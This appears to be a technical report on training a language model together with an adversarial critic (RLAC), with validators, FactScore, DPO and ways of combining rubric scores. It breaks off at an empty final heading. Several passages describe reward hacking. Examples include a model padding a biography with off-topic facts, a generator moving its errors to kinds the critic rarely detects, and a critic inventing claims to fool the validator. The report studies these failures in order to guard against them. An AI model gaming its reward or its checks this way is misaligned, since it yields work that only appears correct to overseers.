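# Training a critic alongside a text generator to find its errors with fewer external checks

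## Why checking limits the training of text generators

Adversarial critic training is a way to improve a language model at producing long outputs, such as biographies or computer programs, that can contain many separate errors. One model, the generator, writes the output. A second model, the critic, identifies a likely error in it, and an external tool checks whether the error is real, for example by searching Wikipedia or running the program. Both models are trained on the result, the generator to make fewer errors and the critic to predict them better. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a system in *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic).

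The critic is meant to reduce the number of external checks. A generator in training produces thousands of texts with dozens of claims in each, and looking up every claim is slow and expensive. Checking programs as thoroughly would mean trying every possible input, which is impossible.

### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning trains a language model in a loop. The model receives a prompt, such as a request for a biography, and writes several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly by chance. Each answer then receives a score, called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the loop repeats. A sum with a known result can be scored by comparing two numbers, but there is no such answer key for a biography.

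The papers use the following terms loosely, so here are the definitions used in this report. The *generator* is the language model in training. A *criterion*, which many papers call a "rubric", is one checkable property that the generator's output should have, such as giving the right birth year or, for a program, handling an empty input. A *validator* is the external tool or process that decides whether an output meets one criterion, and each call to it counts as one *check*. A *critic* is a model that reads an output and names a specific error it probably contains. A *reward model* gives the whole output one score without checking any particular claim.

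*Reward hacking* means raising the training score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, offered to say more about immigration law, and then listed many correct facts about it. The answer did very well on accuracy and detail but had little to do with Leon Wildes.

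### Three ways to score a biography

Wu and colleagues use a biography of Michael Jackson to explain the options for detecting errors during training. Suppose the generator has written eight sentences about him, and one of them gives the release year of *Thriller* as 1984 instead of 1982.

One option is to check everything. A language model splits the text into single facts, the validator checks each one, including the 1984 date, and the reward is the share found to be correct. This stays closest to the criteria, but the number of checks grows with the length of the text. Wu and colleagues count about 17 facts in a four-sentence biography and about 30 in an eight-sentence one. Many of those checks confirm things nobody doubted, such as that Jackson was a singer. The facts can also overlap. A model could plausibly split a sentence that calls Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor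 into six overlapping facts, including that he is a singer, that he is a Hong Kong singer, and that he is a renowned Hong Kong singer, so that one statement counts six times in the score.

A reward model takes far less work to run, because it reads the biography once and returns a score without looking anything up. Whether that score reflects the *Thriller* date depends on what the reward model learned in training, usually from people's choices between pairs of texts. As the generator changes, it starts to write texts unlike any in those pairs. The score can then stop matching quality, and the generator learns whatever raises the score. Wu and colleagues attribute reward hacking to reward models in particular, but the Leon Wildes answer came from experiments with a fact-checking pipeline.

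A critic can instead point to one suspect fact, and the validator checks only that. If the critic picks the wrong *Thriller* date, the validator rejects it, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If it picks Jackson's birthplace and the birthplace is right, the generator gets 1, the critic gets 0, and the wrong date goes unnoticed. Each text needs one check, plus the computing time for the critic to read it and write its proposal. With thirty claims and one false one, a critic that picked at random would find the error one time in thirty, and the generator would get a reward of 1 the other twenty-nine times. Reducing the number of checks this way is worthwhile only if the critic picks much better than chance.

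This kind of reward also doesn't distinguish a slip from a fabrication. A biography with one false claim and one with ten both get 0 if the critic finds an error. The reward does fit the goal Wu and colleagues set, that an output must meet every criterion to count as correct.

### FactScore: splitting, looking up, judging

For biographies, the usual validator is some version of FactScore. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, designed it as a way of measuring how accurate a model's long answers are, before anyone trained on it. The procedure has these steps:

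1. A language model breaks the text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information.
2. For each fact, a search tool retrieves passages from a knowledge source, normally Wikipedia.
3. Another language model reads the passages and the fact and judges whether the source supports it.

FactScore is the fraction of facts in a text that are supported. It counts facts rather than sentences because sentences are too coarse a unit. Min and colleagues found that the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 facts, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

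People first checked the biographies by hand, at a cost of about $4 each. An early 2023 version of ChatGPT was 58% accurate. Its accuracy fell from 80% for well-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and later parts of a biography were less accurate than earlier ones. These patterns are encouraging for training a critic because it could learn them.

The automated version came within two percentage points of the human scores, provided the right judging model was paired with the right generator. That gap is for the average over many facts, where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out. These errors do not cancel when a text's whole reward depends on one verdict, as it does with a critic, and Min and colleagues say that the estimator is imperfect on individual facts. ChatGPT was the better judge of single facts, but most of its mistakes were accepting claims that the source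 did not support.

FactScore also measures only precision, so it ignores omissions. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never mentions how she came to be queen. Another limitation is that "unsupported" can mean either that the evidence contradicts a claim or that it is inconclusive. In *VERISCORE*, which presents a related method, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had annotators compare 320 claims with Google search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore counts both the contradicted and the inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a failed check often means that no evidence was found.

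### FactTune-FS: from scores to training data

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) turned FactScore into a training method called FactTune-FS. It is the main example of exhaustive checking in the comparisons with RLAC.

The method samples several answers to each prompt and computes a FactScore for each answer. It then compares every pair of answers to the same prompt and marks the higher-scoring one as better, dropping ties. This produces *preference pairs* without human labels. Ten biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs. Tian and colleagues used 2,960 biographies for training, ten for each of 296 people. Their Llama-1 model put about 26 facts into a biography before factuality training. At that rate, the validator had to judge roughly 77,000 facts before training could begin.

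With Llama-2, a small open model from Meta, the training cut false facts per biography from 5.2 to 2.0 and raised correct ones from 12.2 to 17.1. Human raters confirmed the improvement for the Llama-1 version, though their estimates of accuracy were lower than FactScore's. They judged 58% of facts correct before training and 85% after, while FactScore gave 67% and 92%. Tian and colleagues also tried a variant with no outside source, FactTune-MC, which asks a model about the same fact 20 times and takes consistent answers as a sign of truth. This cut Llama-2's false facts almost as much, to 2.1, but the biographies were less full than with lookups because correct facts fell to 11.3 instead of rising to 17.1.

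The method discards much of the information that checking provides. Each biography requires about 26 verdicts on particular facts, but the generator learns only which of two biographies had the better average. The preferred one still contains errors, and training makes those more likely too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by training only on the correct sentences of the better text and the incorrect sentences of the worse one.

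### DPO, KL divergence and GRPO

The algorithm that learns from preference pairs is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). For a prompt $x$ with a better text $y_w$ and a worse text $y_l$, it adjusts the model to make this quantity small:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for a frozen earlier copy, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the ratio of the better text's probability to the worse text's rises relative to the same ratio in the frozen copy. Both texts can become less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls by a larger factor. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the copy. DPO needs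 no reward model, and it can learn from pairs scored earlier. Wu and colleagues use it for both the generator and the critic, though they note that other algorithms would also work.

The distance between the trained model and its starting point has a standard measure, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

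To estimate the KL divergence of a trained model from its starting model, we sample many texts from the trained model, divide each text's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If every text the trained model writes is twice as probable as it was under the starting model, the divergence is about 0.69. Many training methods subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, because a model that moves far from its start has more room to exploit a faulty score. The divergence is also useful as a diagnostic, since a model that has moved far without writing better texts has probably been hacking its reward.

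*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) does without pairs. It scores a group of $N$ answers to the same prompt and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, with a cap on how far a single step can go. Four biographies with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 would get 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from them. (The original algorithm also divides by the spread of the group's scores. Chen and colleagues use a later variant without the division.)

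### How long a check takes

GRPO learns from answers the current model has just written, so it cannot rely on scores for earlier answers. The validator has to score new answers as fast as training produces them, and the fact-checking methods were not designed to do that.

VeriScore, for example, improves on FactScore by extracting only claims that evidence could prove or disprove, and by searching Google, so that it can handle more than biographies. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average answer has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims. Evaluating it takes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 more model calls to judge them, about 100 seconds in all. Chen and colleagues report two minutes on average and several minutes for some answers. The biography experiments in RLAC use 120 people for training and ten biographies of each. At 100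 seconds per biography, scoring those 1,200 texts one after another would take 33 hours, and the next round of training needs a new set of texts.

Some of this delay comes from unoptimised software. Chen and colleagues ran the extraction, search and judging steps in parallel on a pool of large models and got the average below five seconds, which would cut the 33 hours to less than two, but all the calls still have to be paid for. Rajendhran and colleagues reduced the calls by training one small model to extract and judge all the claims in a single pass. This made the evaluation 6.6 times faster, but its scores for individual answers correlated with VeriScore's at only 0.80. Meanwhile, the models used as judges have grown. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

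A critic therefore has to be compared with more efficient checking, as well as with exhaustive checking as it was done before. For biographies, it is unclear which works better. For programs, more efficient checking is a weaker alternative, because no amount of parallel computing can test an infinite list of inputs.

### History: fault-finders before 2025

Training a generator against a model that judges its output goes back at least to generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A generator produced images, and a second network, the discriminator, estimated whether a given image was real or generated. The two trained together, so the discriminator became harder to fool as the images improved. RLAC also trains its critic alongside the generator. But the discriminator gave only a probability for the whole image, without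 identifying specific faults, and no external check verified its estimate. The method also suited images better than text, because the generator learns from small corrections passed back from the discriminator, and a choice between two words can't be corrected by a small amount.

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the more useful and truthful information. The proposal rests on the idea that a full argument may be far too large for a person to check, while a debate follows only the line of argument that the opponents contest, so the judge needs to settle only the point where that line ends. Checking one disputed fact instead of thirty saves work in the same way, on a smaller scale. In the paper's modest experiment, two programs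 took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59% to 89%.

Critics that write their objections in prose came a few years later. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on human-written critiques, mostly of summaries, and found that people who read the models' critiques noticed flaws they would otherwise have missed. They also found that a model could often classify an answer as bad without producing a critique that explained why, a limitation that matters for any trained critic.

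OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train a critic called CriticGPT. For *LLM Critics Help Find LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and rewarded the critic partly for finding them. On naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it made fewer of these false reports than it did alone. The researchers did not update ChatGPT while they trained the critic.

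## One round of training, step by step

In every round, RLAC trains the generator on the critic's latest proposals and the critic on the generator's latest texts. The update rules follow from defining an output as correct only if it meets every criterion. Their derivation assumes a critic that never misses an error, although the critic used in training misses many.

### From a list of criteria to a contest

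Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ an output and $C(x)$ the set of criteria that apply to it. The validator's verdict $R(x,y,c)$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $c$ and 0 if it does not. Wu and colleagues look for the generator $\pi$ that most often writes fully correct outputs:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\prod_{c \in C(x)} R(x,y,c)\right] \tag{1}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over the prompts and over the outputs that the generator writes for them. A program that passes four tests out of five gets $1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0 = 0$, the same as a program that passes none. The lowest of its five verdicts is also 0. Because verdicts are only ever 0 or 1, the product and the minimum always agree:

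$$\prod_{c \in C(x)} R(x,y,c) \;=\; \min_{c \in C(x)} R(x,y,c) \tag{2}$$

With graded verdicts they would not. Two criteria scored 0.5 each have a product of 0.25 and a minimum of 0.5. Putting the minimum into the first expression gives

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\min_{c \in C(x)} R(x,y,c)\right] \tag{3}$$

This saves no work yet, since finding the minimum by brute force still means trying every criterion. But one failed criterion settles the matter, and whoever finds it can ignore the rest. Wu and colleagues give this search to the critic. Write $q(c \mid x,y)$ for the probability that the critic proposes criterion $c$ after reading the prompt and the output. The problem becomes

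$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c \sim q(\cdot \mid x,y)}\big[R(x,y,c)\big] \tag{4}$$

Training the generator raises the average verdict and training the critic lowers it, which makes this a max-min game. The critic moves second and reads the finished text before proposing a criterion, so it can pick a different one for every text.

### How good the critic has to be

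Wu and colleagues state that the best generator under (4) is the same as under (1). They give no proof but cite *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), in which Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained image classifiers against worst-case changes to each image. The claim is true, but only for a critic that finds a failed criterion whenever one exists. An average of verdicts can't be lower than the lowest verdict, so any weaker critic makes the training reward higher than the true share of correct outputs.

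The size of the gap is easy to calculate. Suppose a share $p$ of outputs is fully correct, and a single proposal exposes an error in a flawed output with probability $h$. The generator's average reward is then

$$p + (1-p)(1-h)$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $h = 0.4$, this comes to 0.64. Nine in ten outputs contain an error, and the generator still collects almost two thirds of the possible reward. The value 0.4 is realistic. Late in the biography training of Wu and colleagues, the validator still confirmed about 60% of the facts that the trained critic had marked as suspicious, so roughly four proposals in ten were hits. (A few of those texts may have had no errors to find, in which case $h$ for flawed texts was somewhat higher.)

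An inflated reward does harm only when some errors are easier to find than others. If $h$ were the same for every flawed output, the generator could raise its reward only by writing correct outputs more often. But suppose a critic exposes a wrong date 70% of the time and a wrong employer 10% of the time. A generator that stops inventing dates and starts inventing employers raises its reward on those texts from 0.3 to 0.9 without getting any more biographies right. This can't happen in Equation (4), where the critic is always the best possible one for the current generator. RLAC approximates that critic by adjusting its own a little in each round. Wu and colleagues describe a robust generator as the result "upon convergence", but the derivation doesn't guarantee that two models updated in turn will converge.

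Validator errors also matter more as the critic improves. Suppose the validator wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, each independently. A flawless biography with 30 claims then has a 60% chance of containing at least one claim that the validator would reject ($1 - 0.97^{30}$). Checking every claim would lower the biography's score by about 3%, but a perfect critic would find any rejected claim, reduce the score to 0, and be rewarded for it.

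The notation also doesn't fit biographies. The set $C(x)$ depends on the prompt, which makes sense for a program because the problem statement fixes what the program has to do, but the claims in a biography come from the text itself. A text with fewer claims has fewer ways to fail, and an empty one would earn the full reward under (1). Wu and colleagues limit this by telling the generator to write exactly four or exactly eight sentences, though those sentences can still be vague.

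### Several proposals for one output

The obvious remedy for a weak critic is to ask it more than once. If an output fails as soon as any of $N$ proposals exposes an error, and if the proposals are independent, a flawed output passes with probability

$$(1-h)^N$$

For $h = 0.4$ and $N = 4$, this is $0.6^4$, or about 0.13. The generator from the example above would now get an average reward of 0.22 instead of 0.64, much closer to its true accuracy of 0.1.

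Real proposals are not independent, because all four come from the same model reading the same text under the same instruction. For biographies, that instruction is to identify the one sentence with "the most clearly verifiable factual error", so the proposals will often name the same claim. If they always did, four proposals would catch no more errors than one, and 60% of flawed outputs would still pass. Wu and colleagues saw similar repetition in their code experiments, where the tests from a fixed critic became minor variations on earlier ones.

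The hit rate also varies from text to text. Suppose the critic exposes an error 80% of the time in biographies of famous people and never in biographies of obscure ones, with equal numbers of both. Its average hit rate is still 0.4, but half of all flawed biographies pass, because more proposals don't help with the obscure people. Such a gap is plausible in the biography experiments because the generator and the critic start as copies of the same model, so any wrong birthplace that model has learned is in both.

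So 0.13 is optimistic for samples drawn this way. A critic that had to name four different claims could do better than the formula, since it would not repeat itself.

### The algorithm

One round of RLAC, which Wu and colleagues set out as Algorithm 1, has these steps:

1. The generator writes $K$ outputs for each prompt.
2. The critic reads each output and proposes a criterion that the output may fail. For a biography it writes a short reason, the number of the sentence and the wrong claim in at most eight words. For a program it writes one test input, without the expected result.
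3. The validator looks up the claim or runs the test and returns 1 or 0.
4. For each prompt, outputs with verdict 1 become the better texts and outputs with verdict 0 the worse texts in the generator's preference pairs.
5. The critic proposes $N$ criteria for each output, and the validator judges them all. Proposals that expose a real failure become the better half of the critic's preference pairs. The worse half consists of proposals that the output satisfies and proposals that are invalid.
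6. DPO updates the generator on its pairs and the critic on its own.
7. The updated models replace the frozen copies in the DPO formula, and the next round begins.

The last step updates the frozen copy after every round, which weakens the restraint that DPO normally provides. Each round keeps the generator near the previous round's version, but over many rounds it can drift far from the original.

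Wu and colleagues mark the critic's steps as optional. Without them, the critic is fixed.

The printed algorithm takes one criterion per output to train the generator, then draws another $N$ to train the critic. The experiments seem to have used the same $N$ proposals for both. Wu and colleagues describe a good output as one that passes all the critic's checks, and their totals fit this reading. With 120 people, ten biographies each and four proposals per biography, a round takes 4,800 checks. The run with the larger model and eight-sentence biographies took 76,800 checks, or 16 rounds. A separate proposal for the generator would have added 1,200 checks to each round. So in practice each biography takes four checks, compared with one in the Michael Jackson example.

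### An invented round

Suppose the prompt asks for a biography of Marie Curie, the generator writes three, and the critic makes two proposals for each.

| Biography | Actual error | First proposal | Second proposal | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Born in Warsaw: true | Chemistry prize in 1911: true | 1 |
| B | Dates her physics prize to 1905 instead of 1903 | Physics prize in 1905: false | Studied in Paris: true | 0 |
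| C | Dates her death to 1936 instead of 1934 | Born in Warsaw: true | Discovered polonium: true | 1 |

The generator gets two preference pairs, A over B and C over B. A and C are not paired because both passed. DPO therefore raises the probability of C relative to B, just as it does for A, although C has as many errors as B.

The critic gets one pair, from biography B, in which the proposal about the 1905 prize is ranked above the proposal about Paris. Biographies A and C produce no pairs because all their proposals failed, so none ranks above another. The critic won't learn from C that it should look at dates of death. It can learn this only if a later proposal happens to pick such a date and the validator rejects it.

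With a single proposal per output, as in the printed algorithm, the result for B would depend on which proposal came up. If it were the one about Paris, B would also pass. All three biographies would then have a reward of 1, and the generator would learn nothing about Marie Curie in this round.

After the update, the critic is more likely to question prize dates in similar texts, and the generator is less likely to write biographies like B. Once the generator gets its prize dates right, proposals about them no longer expose errors and start to appear as the worse option in the critic's pairs, so the critic has to find something else to question.

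### Choosing K and N

A prompt produces pairs for the generator only if at least one output passes and at least one fails. Otherwise, the validator's checks on that prompt give the generator nothing to train on. The critic can still learn when every output fails, because its pairs compare proposals about the same output, but it learns nothing when every proposal misses.

A larger $K$ makes a mixed result more likely. A larger $N$ catches more flawed outputs, but Wu and colleagues note that it also leaves fewer outputs that pass and requires more checks. The survival formula shows how large the trade-off can be. The table assumes ten outputs per prompt, all flawed, and independent proposals with $h = 0.4$.

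| Proposals per output ($N$) | Flawed outputs that pass | Prompts that produce a generator pair | Checks per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 99% | 10 |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | 20 |
| 4 | 13% | 75% | 40 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 6% | 100 |

With ten proposals per output, almost every verdict is right, but almost no prompt produces a pair. With four proposals, and three outputs per prompt instead of ten, 34% of prompts would produce one. The critic needs at least two proposals per output to form a pair of its own. Under the same assumptions, two proposals include both a hit and a miss in 48% of cases, and four do in 84%.

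Wu and colleagues use $K = 10$ and $N = 4$ for biographies and $K = 8$ and $N = 2$ for programs. They take the values of $K$ from the methods they compare against, FactTune-FS for text and AceCoder, a method that trains on automatically written tests, for code. They argue that the critic should explore more possibilities for each biography because biographies can go wrong in many ways and there are only 120 people to train on. The code experiments have 2,000 problems and tests that give the same result every time, and two proposals already produce plenty of pairs. These arguments are reasonable, but Wu and colleagues do not report an experiment that varies $K$ or $N$. Someone setting up a new task would do better to measure the share of prompts with mixed results in the first round and adjust $N$ from there.

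### All criteria or a weighted sum

Most training on lists of criteria doesn't require an output to meet all of them. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes the default as adding or averaging the scores, with weights if some criteria matter more.

Requiring an output to meet every criterion makes sense when one failure ruins it. A single invalid step invalidates a proof, and a program that crashes on an empty list may cause anything that depends on it to fail. This requirement also means the designer doesn't have to choose weights for the criteria, which Wu and colleagues consider one of the main difficulties. They ask whether a program's handling of even numbers should count for more than its handling of primes, a question with no general answer.

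A sum makes sense when partial success is worth something. An answer that covers three of ten relevant findings is still useful, and one that covers nine is better. Biographies are closer to this case than the objective in (1) implies, because most readers would much prefer one wrong date to ten.

In practice, RLAC falls somewhere between the two aims, depending on how good the critic is. A critic that picked one claim at random would give the generator an average reward equal to the share of true claims, which is FactScore. A perfect critic would give the all-or-nothing reward, which would be useless early in training. The larger model in the biography experiments starts with about 65% of its claims correct. If errors were independent, the chance of all 30 claims in an eight-sentence biography being true would be a few in a million. All ten biographies of every person would fail, and the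 generator would have no pairs to learn from. Training therefore depends on the critic missing some errors, especially in texts that contain few.

Both ways of combining criteria have technical problems. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* shows that when scores are summed, criteria with equal weights can contribute unequally, even if the judge tells good from bad on each. If a judge gives 0.9 for met and 0.1 for unmet on one criterion, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, the first has four times the influence of the second. Turning each score into a yes or no removes this difference, but then many outputs tie.

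Contradictory criteria do harm when a reward adds up points, and more harm when a response must meet every criterion to earn anything. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new criteria during training. In their example, the task was to decide whether a video clip contained a joke. The model copied two of its existing criteria word for word but reversed their signs, so responses earned and lost the same points for the same behaviour. Three of the eight responses would otherwise have scored clearly above average, but they ended up exactly average and had no effect on training. If every criterion had been compulsory, no response could have passed.

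Several designs combine the two approaches. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is a weighted sum over essential and additional criteria, but it drops to 0 if the output fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to use tools safely, groups its criteria into dimensions and gives a whole dimension a penalty score if the agent breaks any strict rule in it. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, object that a plain sum ignores dependencies between criteria. They calculate the reward from a graph of the criteria, so an output gets less credit for a step whose precondition it has not met.

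### A clinical study of summed criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how badly a reward that adds up separate criteria can go wrong. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on medical questions, most of which had a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria. A language model judged each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met.

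They evaluated the result in two ways on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. *Coverage* is the score on each conversation's detailed criteria, which are similar to those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

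Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became almost four times as long, at about 11,700 characters on average. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model's 10,900-character reply failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters of other material. Two judging models that saw the answers without any criteria also preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two thirds of the pairs it could decide and the other in nearly all.

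The researchers could see the cause before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without saying anything useful about it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the change from paraphrasing the answer. An answer that dropped its main advice but mentioned one more checklist item could therefore earn a much higher reward.

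They then kept the wording of the criteria but sorted them into two to five groups for each question. A group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, so naming one item was no longer enough to raise the score. Appropriateness after training was 34.9, recovering 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third, and coverage was slightly higher than with the sum. Making the answers 42% shorter raised appropriateness only to 27.1, so length was not the main cause of the loss.

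The difference comes from how much reward the model gains by improving on one criterion. Under a sum, a reminder to drink water adds a fixed amount, whatever else the answer contains. In a group, it adds on average the group's weight multiplied by the probability that all the other criteria in the group hold, assuming they are independent. With two other criteria, that is 81% of the weight if each holds 90% of the time, but 4% if each holds 20% of the time. The model therefore gains little from meeting an easy criterion until it usually meets the hard ones in the same group.

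This supports the reasoning behind RLAC's objective more than the objective itself. The researchers also rewrote each group as a short description that names a condition for failure, which raised appropriateness to 36.8. Results were similar when they gave partial credit for these descriptions (36.3) and when the judge read the whole original checklist and returned one overall score (36.7). They conclude that the problem is scoring criteria one by one and adding up the scores, but they do not claim that a strict all-or-nothing rule is the best replacement.

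The variant most like RLAC's objective put all the criteria for a question into one description that the answer had to satisfy as a whole. It scored 36.9 for appropriateness but had lower coverage than the version with several groups. In about two thirds of cases, all eight answers to a question got the same reward, so they gave GRPO no training signal. The same problem occurs in RLAC when a prompt's outputs all pass or all fail.

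None of the grouped versions got back to the untrained model's score of 54.1. They still add up the groups, and their answers were still about three times as long as before training. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned the scores, but it agreed with physicians almost as much as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The effect of summing criteria also depends on the subject. In science, where criteria require things like a specific derivation, summing them cut appropriateness by 11.2 points, and grouping the criteria with their original wording recovered very little of that loss. In creative and practical writing, summing raised appropriateness by 16 points. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions that call for broad answers, the model trained on a plain sum scored 62.9, compared with 61.1 for the model trained on rewritten groups.

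## Building the validator and closing its loopholes

Every reward described so far, strict or summed, is calculated as if the verdict on each criterion were correct. In RLAC, the verdicts are also the only outside information the two models receive during training. The biography critic starts with the same knowledge as the generator, and only the validator has access to Wikipedia.

Nothing else in the system corrects the validator's mistakes. If the validator accepts a false claim, the generator can keep making it, and the critic learns not to flag such claims. If the validator rejects a true claim, the critic learns to look for similar claims, and the generator learns to stop writing them. For example, if the validator mishandled dates in the old Russian calendar, the generator could learn to leave birth dates out of biographies of Russian writers.

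### Biographies: the entailment check

The biography critic returns a sentence number and a claim. Wu and colleagues' validator first tests *textual entailment*, meaning whether the numbered sentence implies the claim. If it doesn't, the claim counts against the critic as an invalid proposal. Otherwise, the validator checks the claim against Wikipedia, using the part of FactScore that judges single facts.

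Without the entailment check, the critic could earn rewards by making up claims. For example, a biography might correctly say "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815". The critic could cite this sentence but report its error as the claim "Ada Lovelace was born in Paris". Wikipedia contradicts that claim, so a validator that only looked it up would reward the critic and give the generator 0 for a correct sentence. The critic could report the same error in every biography and earn a reward whenever the person was born elsewhere, without reading the biographies.

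This would ruin the training data for both models. While the critic used the trick only sometimes, biographies would pass or fail mostly by luck. If half of all proposals were inventions and each biography received four, even a flawless biography would pass only one time in sixteen. Once every proposal was an invention, every biography would fail and every proposal would succeed, so neither model would get any preference pairs. The critic's hit rate would be nearly 100%, so anyone tracking it could think training was going well.

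One of the published examples shows what a legitimate proposal looks like. The generator had written that the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud was the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. The trained critic cited that sentence but attacked only the location, on the grounds that the prayer took place in a church hall in New York. The sentence does imply that the prayer was in a mosque, so the claim is fair, and the validator doesn't have to settle who was first. (The claim is 15 words long, although the critic's instructions allow eight, so nothing seems to enforce that limit.)

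Some gaps remain. A sentence that calls someone "widely recognised" implies that claim, but Wikipedia may neither support nor contradict it. FactScore counts it as unsupported, so a critic can collect rewards by flagging vague praise while missing a wrong date. The validator also does not check the critic's reason, so a correct guess with a nonsensical explanation earns full reward. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the entailment check is wrong. A check that is too strict penalises the critic for fair paraphrases, and one that is too lenient accepts claims with an altered year.

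### Programs: the reference solution

A critic that wrote complete tests for programs could also cheat, by giving any input a wrong expected output so that every correct program would fail. RLAC's critic therefore supplies only the input. The expected output comes from a *reference solution*, another program for the same problem, which neither the generator nor the critic sees.

The training problems come from the AceCoder dataset, which has tests but no reference solutions. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model from Alibaba, write solutions, and kept only those that passed the original tests. They give a pass rate of 99.7% for the resulting set. The validator handles each of the critic's inputs as follows:

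1. It runs the reference solution on the input. If this does not produce a well-defined output, the input is invalid and the proposal counts against the critic.
2. It runs the generator's program on the same input.
3. It compares the two outputs. The verdict is 1 if they match and 0 if they differ or if the generator's program crashes.

A crash counts as an error only if the reference solution can handle the same input. Otherwise, the critic could win with nonsense input that would crash any program.

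But an input can be unfair even if it causes no crash. If a problem promises positive integers and the critic sends −1, the reference and a correct program may return different arbitrary numbers. Correct programs can also disagree when the problem is ambiguous. Asked for the second-largest number in the list 5, 5, 3, one might return 5 and another 3, and both readings are defensible. Comparing outputs also marks correct programs wrong when a problem has several right answers, such as finding a shortest route through a maze. Training would push the critic towards all these inputs just as it does towards real bugs. Checking inputs against the limits in the problem statement would remove the invalid ones, and problems with several right answers need a comparison written for them.

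A wrong reference solution can cost the generator its reward for a correct program. It can also hide an error, because if the program makes the same mistake as the reference, their outputs match and no input from the critic can expose it. Shared mistakes are a particular concern here because one of the two generators in the code experiments started from the same model that wrote the references. The references are better than that model's usual output only because the original tests filtered out the failures. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote those tests, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the tests contain errors, so the 99.7% measures agreement with imperfect tests. The filter also restricts training to problems that the reference model can solve at least once, since the others have no reference.

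To test whether the shared origin mattered, Wu and colleagues repeated the training with reference solutions from GPT-4o. The generator then averaged 56.5 on the coding benchmarks, compared with 56.6 with the Qwen references and 55.1 before training. So the improvement does not depend on references from the generator's own family. The experiment is weaker evidence about how many references are wrong, because GPT-4o may well misread a problem the same way when it writes the solution and the test.

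### Training on random verdicts

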